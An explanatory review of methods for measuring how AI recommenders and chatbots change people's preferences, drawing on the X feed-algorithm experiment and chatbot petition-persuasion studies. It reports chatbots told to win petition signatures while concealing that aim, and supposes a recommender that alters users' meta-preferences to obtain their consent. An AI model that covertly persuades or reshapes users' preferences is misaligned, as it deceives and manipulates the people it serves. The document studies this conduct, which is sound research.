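# Stated attitudes, revealed behavior and reflective endorsement as measures of preference change

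## Three ways to measure a change in what someone wants

In research on how AI systems affect people, preference change means a difference between what a person wants after using a system and what they would have wanted without it. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles a person sees, can cause such changes, and so can chatbots that give advice or argue a case. To detect a change, researchers compare people who used the system with people who did not. The outcome variable they compare is generally what people say in a survey, what people do, or whether people approve of the change after thinking it over.

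These measures can give different results. Feed algorithms infer preferences from past behavior, but Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) observe in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* that what drives engagement often differs from what users value.

Economists often use "preference" to mean a choice of one option over another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines it more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. The broader definition suits studies of AI influence, where what changes may be a political opinion, a taste or a habit.

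A **stated attitude** is an opinion, rating or priority that a person reports when asked, usually on a survey scale. It is evidence of how the person evaluates something at that moment, in the question's terms.

**Revealed behavior** is what a person does (clicks, follows, signs, donates), read as evidence of what they want. A choice shows only what someone picked from the available options under particular conditions. Inferring what the person wants requires an assumption about how well people choose. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that observation alone cannot supply that assumption, because an observer needs some normative premise to learn both an agent's preferences and how rational the agent is.

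**Reflective endorsement** is a person's approval of one of her preferences, or of the way it changed, after considering it with relevant information. Researchers usually measure it by asking, as they do with stated attitudes. They might ask whether she approves of her view of a tax, or of how she came to hold it, rather than what she thinks of the tax.

### What a comparison of averages can establish

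Let M be any of these measures: a survey score, a weekly count of articles, or a 1 for "endorses" and a 0 for "does not". The treatment effect of a system on M is then

effect = (average of M among exposed people) − (average of M among comparable unexposed people).

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explains why the formula uses averages. Each person has two potential responses, one with the exposure and one without, and the effect on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program. Her teachers can see her score at the end of the year, but not the score she would have had after a year of the standard program. Researchers therefore estimate the average response with exposure from one group of people and the average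 without it from another. Subtracting one average from the other is sound if the groups are comparable, and random assignment makes that plausible because chance decides who gets the exposure. When people choose their own exposure, heavy users of a feed may have already differed from light users before they began using it.

An average effect of this kind may not match the effect on any individual. The mean on a survey scale rises by one point if everyone moves up by one, but also if half the sample moves up by three and the other half moves down by one. Holland warns that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". Researchers can look for such variation by computing the effect separately in subgroups. A difference between subgroups shows that the effect is not constant, while similar results make a constant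 effect plausible but don't prove it. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives identical twins as a case in which researchers could recover an individual effect, but only by assuming that nothing except the treatment made the twins' outcomes differ.

According to Holland, measuring a change by comparing the same person before and after an exposure rests on two assumptions. The person's unexposed response must stay the same over time, and going through the first condition and measurement must not affect the second. A light switch meets both assumptions, but opinions often meet neither, because events intervene and a question can set people thinking about a subject they had ignored. In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how interaction with AI shapes preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of work on the effects of asking and conclude that eliciting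 preferences is itself an intervention in how they form.

### An invented news reader

In a hypothetical example, a woman uses a news app with a personalized feed for three months. Over that time, her stated support for building nuclear power stations rises from 4 to 5 on a 7-point scale, and the number of articles she reads on the subject rises from 2 to 9 a week. A researcher then shows her a list of what she read and asks what she thinks of both changes. She stands by her new opinion because she finds the arguments good, but she rejects the reading habit because most of the articles repeated each other and she wishes she had spent the time differently.

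A researcher who had only the survey would report a small shift in the reader's opinion, one step on a six-step scale. The click log alone suggests a much bigger change, because her reading of these articles has more than quadrupled. That looks like a strong new interest, and a feed trained on clicks would supply more of the same. On reflection, she accepts one change and rejects the other, and she wants the feed to show her fewer such articles.

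None of these is a treatment effect yet. If comparable readers without the app also moved from 4 to 5, because an energy crisis was in the news, then the feed had no average effect on opinion. If their reading rose from 2 articles to 7, the average effect on reading is closer to two articles than seven. This kind of comparison is harder to make for reflective endorsement. A reader who never had the feed can say whether she stands by her present opinion, so a researcher can compare rates of endorsement across the two groups. But she can't approve or reject a change caused by the feed, because she never had one, so there is no average from the unexposed group to subtract for that question.

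### Why survey answers mislead

The wording and order of questions affect survey answers. Kanwal and Tran recount a classic demonstration by Kahneman and Tversky, in which people favored a medical treatment when its outcomes were given as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical. Respondents may also hide their views or give the answer they think the researcher wants.

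People also often do not know what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI's help (mean rank 2.06), but it had almost no relation to when they actually chose help. Effort (mean rank 2.18) was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6. The two ranks are close, so their order matters less than the importance people gave to a factor that barely predicted their choices. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues offer a psychological explanation in *Human bias in algorithm design*: people know the result of an intuitive decision ("those nachos are better") but often do not know the process that produced it.

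That would make surveys a better guide to what people like than to why they like it, and perhaps better on concrete matters than on abstract ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) provides some support for the second idea. People's general priorities matched the broad profile of attributes in their evaluations of chatbot answers, but the average match with text features designed to stand in for those attributes was near zero. Requests about length, which is concrete, did track the weight people gave to length.

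### Why choices mislead

Economists have identified many cases in which people's choices don't reflect what they want. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, meaning the person's actual interests. They name five conditions under which the two tend to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and trade-offs between the present and the future.

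Evidence on passive choice comes from four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% belonged to the plan six months after hire. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% did. Employees' wishes about retirement are unlikely to have differed that much under the two defaults, yet algorithms trained on the two sets of records would confidently reach opposite conclusions about what workers want.

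Someone who favors the present can reveal one preference when she plans an investment and the opposite preference when it is time to make it. Beshears and colleagues give the example of an investment that costs 4 units and pays 6 one period later, and a person who gives everything after the present moment half weight. While both the cost and the benefit are in the future, the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her, so she plans to make it. When the day comes, the cost counts in full and the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she backs out.

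Habit also makes behavior a less accurate measure of what people want. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, the users spent 22% less time on Facebook than before, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habitual. Choices are also limited to what people are offered. If the invented reader's feed offered little besides nuclear power, her nine articles are weaker evidence of her preferences than they seem.

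Still, behavior carries information that words do not. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had people convey their preferences to an AI through either a written prompt or choices. The choices were more predictive, and as few as two matched the predictive value of a prompt, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words. People also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one. But the study measured how well each method predicted what people would pick, so it doesn't show whether they would endorse those picks on reflection.

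### A model in which engagement rises and welfare falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what happens when a well-meaning platform treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction. They start with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have less reason to wonder whether the guest wanted it refilled.

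Their model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and the user goes through a stream of items one at a time. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item grabs system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this property moreishness.

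A session then has two phases. While system 2 still wants more, the user gains v − W per item on average, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items. After system 2 has had enough, the user stays for as long as successive items keep grabbing system 1, which is p/(1 − p) items on average, and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

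If the first expression is negative, the user anticipates this through system 2 and does not visit. The platform can measure session length but not value. The figures below use invented inputs, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 items | 3.0 |
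| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 items | 1.5 |

In both altered versions the session grows from five items to six. The user is better off in one and considerably worse off in the other, but the platform can't tell which has happened from session length. If the platform keeps raising p, the net value reaches zero when sessions reach 7.5 items, and beyond that the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who use a service heavily and then delete their accounts.

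They also show that moreishness is not always bad. If content that grabs system 1 is also more valuable to system 2, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before diverging.

Two features of the model limit what it can show about preference change. First, it assumes, rather than shows, that system 2's preferences are the real ones. Second, v, p and q describe content that the platform selects, while the user's tastes stay fixed, so behavior changes in the model because the content does. The invented reader may therefore have gone from two articles to nine without any change in what she wants.

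The model also implies that some behaviors are better evidence than others. System 2 determines whether someone opens the app, while system 1 strongly influences whether they keep scrolling. Morewedge and colleagues report an audit of Facebook that fits this. An algorithm trained on the posts people consumed in their news feeds showed more bias against out-groups than one trained on their choice of friends, which is more deliberate.

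### Why reflection misleads

Asking people to reflect should correct for hasty answers and habit, but it introduces other errors, the best known of which is rationalization. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that after making a choice, people come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Someone who has spent three months reading about nuclear power has a motive to conclude that the time was well spent. People can also simplify their reasons when they recall them. In the study of writing assistance, 20.3% of the justifications people gave on the spot mentioned urgency, compared with 66% of 50 accounts that participants wrote after the task.

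The result also depends on how the researcher prompts the reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method in which a language model guides users through a reflective dialogue, on the view that people form preferences in new contexts by reflecting rather than already having them. If that view is right, the same reader could judge her habit differently when asked about wasted evenings than when asked about being an informed citizen, and neither judgment would be obviously wrong.

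It is also unsettled which conditions make a judgment reflective. The usual list includes full information, time to think and freedom from pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that such a list already expresses preferences about preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. The same objection applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' decision to favor system 2.

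### Endorsing the result and endorsing the change

A person can endorse the result of a preference change, meaning she approves of the preference she now has, or endorse the change itself, meaning she approves of how she came to have it. Franklin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a "meta-preference", a preference about what one's preferences are or will be, and a "preference-change preference", a preference about how they form.

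As for the results of a change, Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, classify preferences by whether a person likes something and whether she likes having that preference. If she enjoys a film but wishes she didn't, they call it a guilty pleasure. The reverse is someone who dislikes exercise and dislikes that about herself. To the extent that the invented reader enjoyed reading articles in bed, her habit is a guilty pleasure.

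Suppose a woman's news feed changes her opinion on nuclear power, and she later learns that it left out nearly every article on the other side. She reads several of them and keeps her new opinion, but she is angry about the feed. She endorses the opinion but not the way she came to it. A man who takes a wine course might have the opposite reaction. He has no complaint about how the course trained his palate, but he is sorry that he can no longer enjoy the cheap bottles he used to buy. To detect both her anger and his regret, a researcher has to ask people how they feel about their present view and about how it was formed.

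Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome preference shifts from unwelcome ones, because a recommender can cause a shift that its user is glad of. They suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone should ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers. They admit that the recommender might get around this by altering the user's meta-preferences and then obtaining consent honestly.

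An endorsement-based target is an alignment goal that requires a system to act, or to change people, only in ways they would endorse on reflection. One formal version, from Kanwal and Tran, rules out any policy that leaves a person too dissatisfied with the course of events, judged by her final preferences. The choice of measure matters because developers cannot observe endorsement directly and have to train and test on something they can record. Developers who measured clicks would count the reader's nine articles as a success, while those who used her survey answer would not count them. Even her considered verdict would be a circular standard if the system had shaped it.

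## X's feed algorithm, measured by survey answers and followed accounts

In the summer of 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab, which was the default, used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to test whether the algorithm changes people's political opinions. They measured stated attitudes through survey answers and revealed behavior through the accounts people followed.

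### The experiment and its results

The polling firm YouGov recruited active X users in the United States, and 4,965 of them completed surveys at the start and end of the study. Each person was randomly assigned a feed to use for the seven weeks in between, and YouGov paid them $2.50 for keeping to that feed and returning for the final survey.

Before the experiment, 24% of the participants used the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one. The researchers analyzed the two groups separately. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those assigned to switch with those assigned to stay gives the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of turning it off. Both comparisons group people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. About 85% said they had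 kept to it always or most of the time, and correcting for the rest barely changed the estimates.

| Outcome | Began chronological: stayed → switched on | Difference (points) | Began algorithmic: stayed → switched off | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% → 82.1% | +5.2 | 80.5% → 78.9% | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% → 42.5% | +4.7 | 43.3% → 44.3% | +0.9 |
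| Calls Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% → 25.2% | +5.5 | 23.4% → 22.4% | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% → 40.9% | +7.4 | 41.0% → 40.2% | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% → 11.7% | +3.7 | 9.8% → 10.0% | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinion to the right. People gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. All five differences for switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of those for switching it off are.

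Two other survey measures, partisanship and affective polarization, did not move in either direction. Partisanship is the party people identify with, and affective polarization is the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

Switching the algorithm on had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Dolan (2026), in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, quotes one of the researchers, Philine Widmer, who concedes that effects of this size are conventionally considered small but adds that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years.

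Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

The direction of the shift was observed on one platform at one time. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger argues that knowledge from one-off field experiments goes out of date quickly because the platforms keep changing. That is a good reason not to assume that X's algorithm has the same effect today, but it matters less for comparing survey answers with behavior.

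### Opinions on issues moved, but party loyalties did not

If the researchers had asked only about partisanship and affective polarization, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect. They argue that these measures showed no effect because party loyalties are rigid and unlikely to shift over a few weeks. The communication researcher Judith Möller, in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, considers this pattern typical of media effects. News coverage often changes which issues people find important but seldom changes the party they identify with. In her view, the experiment does not show that media content can fundamentally alter political attitudes.

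The questions whose answers changed also measure different things. A ranking of policy areas comes closest to a preference about what government should do, though someone may rank immigration higher because she has recently read a lot about it. Whether the Trump investigations are contrary to the rule of law is partly a question of fact and law. The answers therefore show that people's judgments changed, but not how much of the change was in what they want and how much was in what they believe.

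The timing of survey questions also matters. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes an experiment in which Twitter users said how they felt about their political in-group and out-group after each post they read. It reports that posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left people feeling worse about their out-group than posts from a chronological feed did. Those reactions may fade within minutes, in which case a general survey weeks later would not detect them.

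Gauthier and colleagues asked about partisanship and feelings toward the parties in both surveys, but asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the final one. For those last three topics, comparing the groups' final answers gives an average effect, but it can't show how any one participant's answers changed.

### A follow as evidence and as a cause

To find out how the algorithm changed people's feeds, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organizations were 58% less common, while posts from political activists were 27% more common.

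People who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up following more conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow more liberal accounts. The new follows then changed what their chronological feeds showed. At the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in those feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. The same comparison on feeds recorded before the experiment showed no such difference.

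The study's main explanation for why switching the algorithm off had no effect is that users still follow the accounts they found through it. Suppose the algorithm shows a user an activist she did not know about, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still sees his posts, because that feed consists of the accounts she follows.

A follow is evidence of a user's preference, since she chose to see more of that account, but it also affects what she sees next. This makes follows hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher finds that a woman follows conservative activists and holds conservative views on immigration. She may have followed them because she already held those views, or she may hold those views because she has been reading their posts. The same ambiguity affects a recommender that infers her tastes from her follows, and some of that data also resulted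 from the recommender's own earlier suggestions.

Random assignment shows that the algorithm changed both whom people followed and their opinions. It does not show that the follows caused the change in opinions, because the experiment did not randomly assign follows. During the seven weeks, people on the algorithmic feed also saw conservative posts from accounts they never followed, and those posts could have changed their opinions directly.

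No participant went through both switches, so the claim that new follows outlast the algorithm combines evidence from people who switched it on and acquired follows with evidence from people who switched it off, after perhaps years of use, and kept theirs. An opinion can also last without further exposure because the person has made up her mind. Gauthier and colleagues write only that the follows help explain the asymmetry, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

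In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the experiment's effects to amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. He says the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in this setting happened to be conservative content, and users adapt by following it. If he is right, a system that optimizes only for attention can shift political opinion as a by-product.

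### How good the behavioral data are

The evidence on followed accounts comes from far fewer people than the evidence on opinions, because only 2,387 participants, a little under half the sample, agreed to share their X usernames. Only 556 of them had started on the chronological feed, and the finding about switching the algorithm on is based entirely on this group. People who share a username with researchers may also differ from those who refuse.

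The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Gauthier and colleagues describe the 3.7-point difference as a higher likelihood of following any conservative account. In groups of 286 and 270, that would amount to about ten people, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from roughly −1 to 9 points. The published interval is 0.5 to 7.0 points, which is too narrow for a yes-or-no outcome in groups of this size. In their regression results, they label the corresponding outcomes as shares, so the 3.7 points may instead be a difference in the average share of a person's followed accounts that are conservative. In that case, the number of people who followed a conservative account for the first time is unknown.

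The researchers collected the lists only once, after the final survey. They can compare the two groups at the end, but they can't say which accounts a given person added or dropped in those seven weeks.

Use of X, the other measure that sounds like behavior, was also self-reported. Participants said whether they were using the platform more or less than before, which people often judge poorly. The experiment ran without X's cooperation, which kept the company out of the research but left no usage logs to check the answers against. In the switched-on group, 82.1% reported using X no less than before, compared with 76.8% of those whose feed stayed the same. These figures are evidence of what people remember or are willing to say about their use. The survey found no significant effect on well-being.

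Möller also raises the concern that people who had to change feeds were more likely to drop out. Their dropout rate was 22.7%, against 20.9% for people who kept the same feed, and Gauthier and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. They also calculated how much the results could change if the dropouts had been unusual, and concluded that dropout does not account for the findings.

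### Why switching off can't show that nothing happened

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of a feed algorithm's political effects had found none. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) worked with Meta to move a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US presidential election.

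Behavior changed, with time spent on Facebook falling by 21%, according to *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

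It is tempting to conclude that the algorithm had never influenced those attitudes, but the design could not show that. Let d be the change in opinion that the algorithm caused before the study began, and r the fraction of that change that fades once it is off. If nothing else about the feed matters, then

effect of switching off = −r × d.

The result is zero if the algorithm never changed anyone's opinion (d = 0) or if it changed opinions a lot and the change lasted (r = 0). More participants would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish these two cases. To tell them apart, researchers need people who have not yet used the algorithm, and nearly everyone on Facebook in 2020 had.

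Cunningham (2023) calculates that the Meta experiments could rule out effects on affective polarization larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, measured after a month and a half on average. An experiment that precise would detect an attitude shift of 0.12 standard deviations that an algorithm had caused earlier, the size of the overall effect on X, only if more than a quarter of the shift faded before the survey. Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, though he doubts on other grounds that social media is the main cause of American polarization.

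The X experiment included people who were new to the algorithm, or at least had not been using it, and it found an effect among them. Its switch-off result agrees with Meta's. The estimated effect on the combined index of political opinions was 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported P value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal of the switch-on effect would have been −0.12, well outside that range. Neither study found an effect on affective polarization.

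The raw percentages are also consistent with a lasting change. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, anti-Zelensky sentiment was 40.9%, almost the same as the 41.0% among people who had used the algorithm all along. It was 33.4% among those who stayed on the chronological feed.

But the two groups had chosen their own feeds before the experiment, so they may already have differed. Chronological users were somewhat older and more educated, and they used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Someone who deliberately turned off an algorithm may react differently to it than someone who never changed the default.

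Seven weeks may also be too short to see a reversal. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a study of alternative feed rankings, cites evidence that users take about three months to respond fully to a change in a platform. Over a longer period, people might get bored with the accounts they already followed, and those accounts might then influence them less. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues similarly suggested that even three months may have been too short. They also noted that participants' friends still used the algorithm and could pass along what it showed them.

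If the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow, then leaving a platform should have effects that switching off the algorithm does not, because leaving also removes those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. Cunningham points out that this result depends heavily on the measure, because the polarization index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Quitting Facebook changes what news people see, even if it doesn't change their attitudes. Without that question, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant, and neither of the two measures of affective polarization showed a significant change.

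Some effects of switching off the algorithm may not show up in individual surveys. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how users would engage with the opinion leaders they already follow if their feed were chronological. Their attention would spread more evenly across those leaders, and the debate overall would be less segregated. This result comes from a model rather than an experiment, but it suggests that who engages with whom can change while each person's stated attitudes stay the same.

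The Meta experiment also has a problem with its comparison group. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its news feed after the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud, so for part of the study the people who kept the algorithmic feed were using an unusual version of it. This matters most for the finding that the algorithmic feed showed less untrustworthy content, which may not hold in ordinary times.

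### What neither study asked

Neither experiment included a question about whether users approved of how they had changed. Two users could show the same changes in their survey answers and followed accounts but judge those changes differently. One might be glad that the algorithm introduced her to the commentators she now follows, while the other might object on learning that it had cut posts from news organizations by more than half.

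That the follows lasted does not settle the matter, because keeping a follow is a passive choice, like staying in a default retirement plan.

With lists of followed accounts from the beginning and end of the experiment, it would have cost researchers little to show each participant the accounts she had added and ask which she wanted to keep. People on the chronological feed add accounts too, so comparing the share each group wanted to keep would be fair. If those on the algorithmic feed wanted to drop a much larger share of their new follows, that would suggest the algorithm had led them to choices they did not endorse.

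A second question could have covered participants' opinions. Those who had switched the algorithm on could have read a short description of what it promoted and demoted, then said whether they stood by their current views and were content with how they had reached them. They would be answering just after seven weeks on the feed, so the researchers would still have to decide whether to judge the change by participants' July preferences or their September ones.

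## Chatbot persuasion, measured by opinions, petition signatures and donations

Chatbot persuasion experiments are much shorter than the seven-week X study. A participant rates a political proposal, talks to a chatbot for a few minutes and rates the proposal again. Most of these experiments have measured only these stated attitudes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also let participants sign a real petition and donate real money, so they measured both attitudes and actions after the same conversation.

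### Two experiments with real petitions

The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a paid online survey panel, and collected 8,000 responses in September 2025 and another 9,950 in March 2026. They preregistered both studies, publishing their main analysis plans in advance. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs on farms. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it on 7-point scales, then had a text conversation with a leading AI model, which lasted about seven minutes on average. For roughly 80% of participants, the model was instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest, the control group, talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

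Everyone then repeated the ratings and had the chance to sign the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization and clicked a button.

| Outcome | Effect in study 1 | Effect in study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
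| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points (8 pence) | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | not measured |
| Support for the petition | +0.20 with facts about the issue, +0.07 with other prompts | +0.15 |
| Support for the organization | measured | +0.18 |

The last two rows give effects in standard deviations of the ratings people gave before the conversation. An effect of 0.15 is close to the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found for X's algorithm. The effect on signing was larger. The rise of 19.7 percentage points is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5. A researcher who measured only the ratings would have reported a slight effect, even though the conversations produced nearly one extra signature for every five people.

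The conversations had less effect on the other actions than on signing. The effect on clicks was no longer significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that these are small actions by people who were paid for their attention, and that few people outside a survey might sit through such a conversation.

Like a follow on X, a signature also affects what people see next, because signers agree to receive the organization's emails.

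### Effects on opinion did not predict effects on signing

The researchers estimated how much each version of the chatbot affected support for the petition and the rate of signing. There were 15 versions in the first study, combining five AI models with three kinds of persuasive prompt, and eight in the second, one for each persuasion strategy. Versions that changed opinions more showed little tendency to win more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

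Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Versions they rated higher had larger effects on petition support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The corresponding correlations for signing were −0.15 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero.

The strategies in the second study show the same split. One prompt told the model to supply facts, evidence and expert findings. It was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge raised it by 20.6. A combined prompt, which let the model choose among all the techniques during the conversation, raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

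Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that information drives changes in attitude but not in behavior. That is a little too strong, because the information strategy raised petition signing by 16 points, although it had no advantage over the other strategies. Even so, the result is a problem for research that ranks chatbots, prompts or human persuaders by how far they shift opinions, because the ranking may not hold for behavior.

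### How much 15 and 8 data points can rule out

Both correlations come from thousands of people but very few data points, since each version of the chatbot counts once. With n points, a correlation r reaches the usual 5% significance level only if its size exceeds

t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is the critical value from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For 15 points, t is 2.16 and the threshold is 0.51. For 8 points, t is 2.45 and the threshold is 0.71. If the true correlation were 0.4, both studies would probably have missed it.

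By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is −0.47 to 0.55 in the first study and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. The first study therefore makes it unlikely that effects on opinion track effects on signing as closely as they track learning. Neither study rules out a moderate correlation.

The small differences between strategies make it harder to detect a link between their effects on petition support and on signing. Effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, and effects on petition support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. With about 1,000 people per strategy, each signing rate has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The researchers' test for differences between the strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, compared with an average of 7 if the strategies had been equally effective. Roughly a third of the variation in signing effects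 is therefore noise, which pulls the observed correlation toward zero. A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.4, or less once noise in the attitude effects is included.

The results for the issue facts are better evidence than the correlations. In the first study, the issue-facts prompt moved petition support almost three times as far as the other prompts (0.20 against 0.07), yet signing rose by about 12 points with it and 13 with the others. The researchers noticed this only while exploring the data. They then preregistered the comparison for the second study, which used new participants. Again, the facts gave no advantage in signing.

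A correlation across versions of a chatbot also isn't direct evidence about individuals. Suppose strategy A changes the minds of 10 people in 100, strategy B changes the minds of 6, and everyone whose mind changes signs the petition. If A also prompts 6 existing supporters to sign and B prompts 10, each strategy produces 16 extra signatures. Comparing the two strategies would then show no link between changing minds and signing, even though everyone who changed their mind signed.

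Data on individuals would help, but researchers still couldn't see whether a woman who signed would have done so without the conversation.

Researchers can check how well a person's attitudes predict her actions. In an experiment described in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), chatbots with different personalities asked people to donate to a charity. Participants' earlier attitudes to charitable giving were only a weak predictor of how much they gave. Their feelings were a better predictor, and each extra point on a scale of how positive they felt was associated with €0.52 more in donations. These results are associations. The weak link between attitudes and donations is not surprising, because a general attitude to charity is very different from an opinion about one charity.

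### Persuasion and mobilization

Hackenburg and colleagues also split participants by their opinion before the conversation, counting anyone who rated the petition above 5 out of 7 as a supporter. Opinions moved mostly among non-supporters, while signing rose mostly among supporters. The researchers relate this to the distinction in political campaigning between persuasion, which changes people's minds, and mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. The split was exploratory, so the result needs confirming in a new sample.

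Part of this pattern could come from the scale, because someone who starts at 7 can't report more support. A check the researchers ran suggests that this ceiling does not explain the pattern.

Another possibility is that one underlying change shows up differently in the two groups. Suppose that people sign once their enthusiasm reaches 6. A conversation that moves a skeptic from 2 to 4 changes her rating considerably, but she still doesn't sign. A sympathizer who moves from 5.8 to 6.1 rounds his rating to 6 both times, but he now signs. This explanation doesn't require separate mechanisms. But if it were complete, a strategy that raised enthusiasm more would also win more signatures, and the issue facts raised enthusiasm more without doing so. Something other than people's opinion of the petition must have affected whether they signed.

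It is therefore unclear whether the extra signatures reflect a preference change. A supporter of the petition on pigs may want the same law as before. The simplest interpretation is that the chatbot got her to act on a preference she already had.

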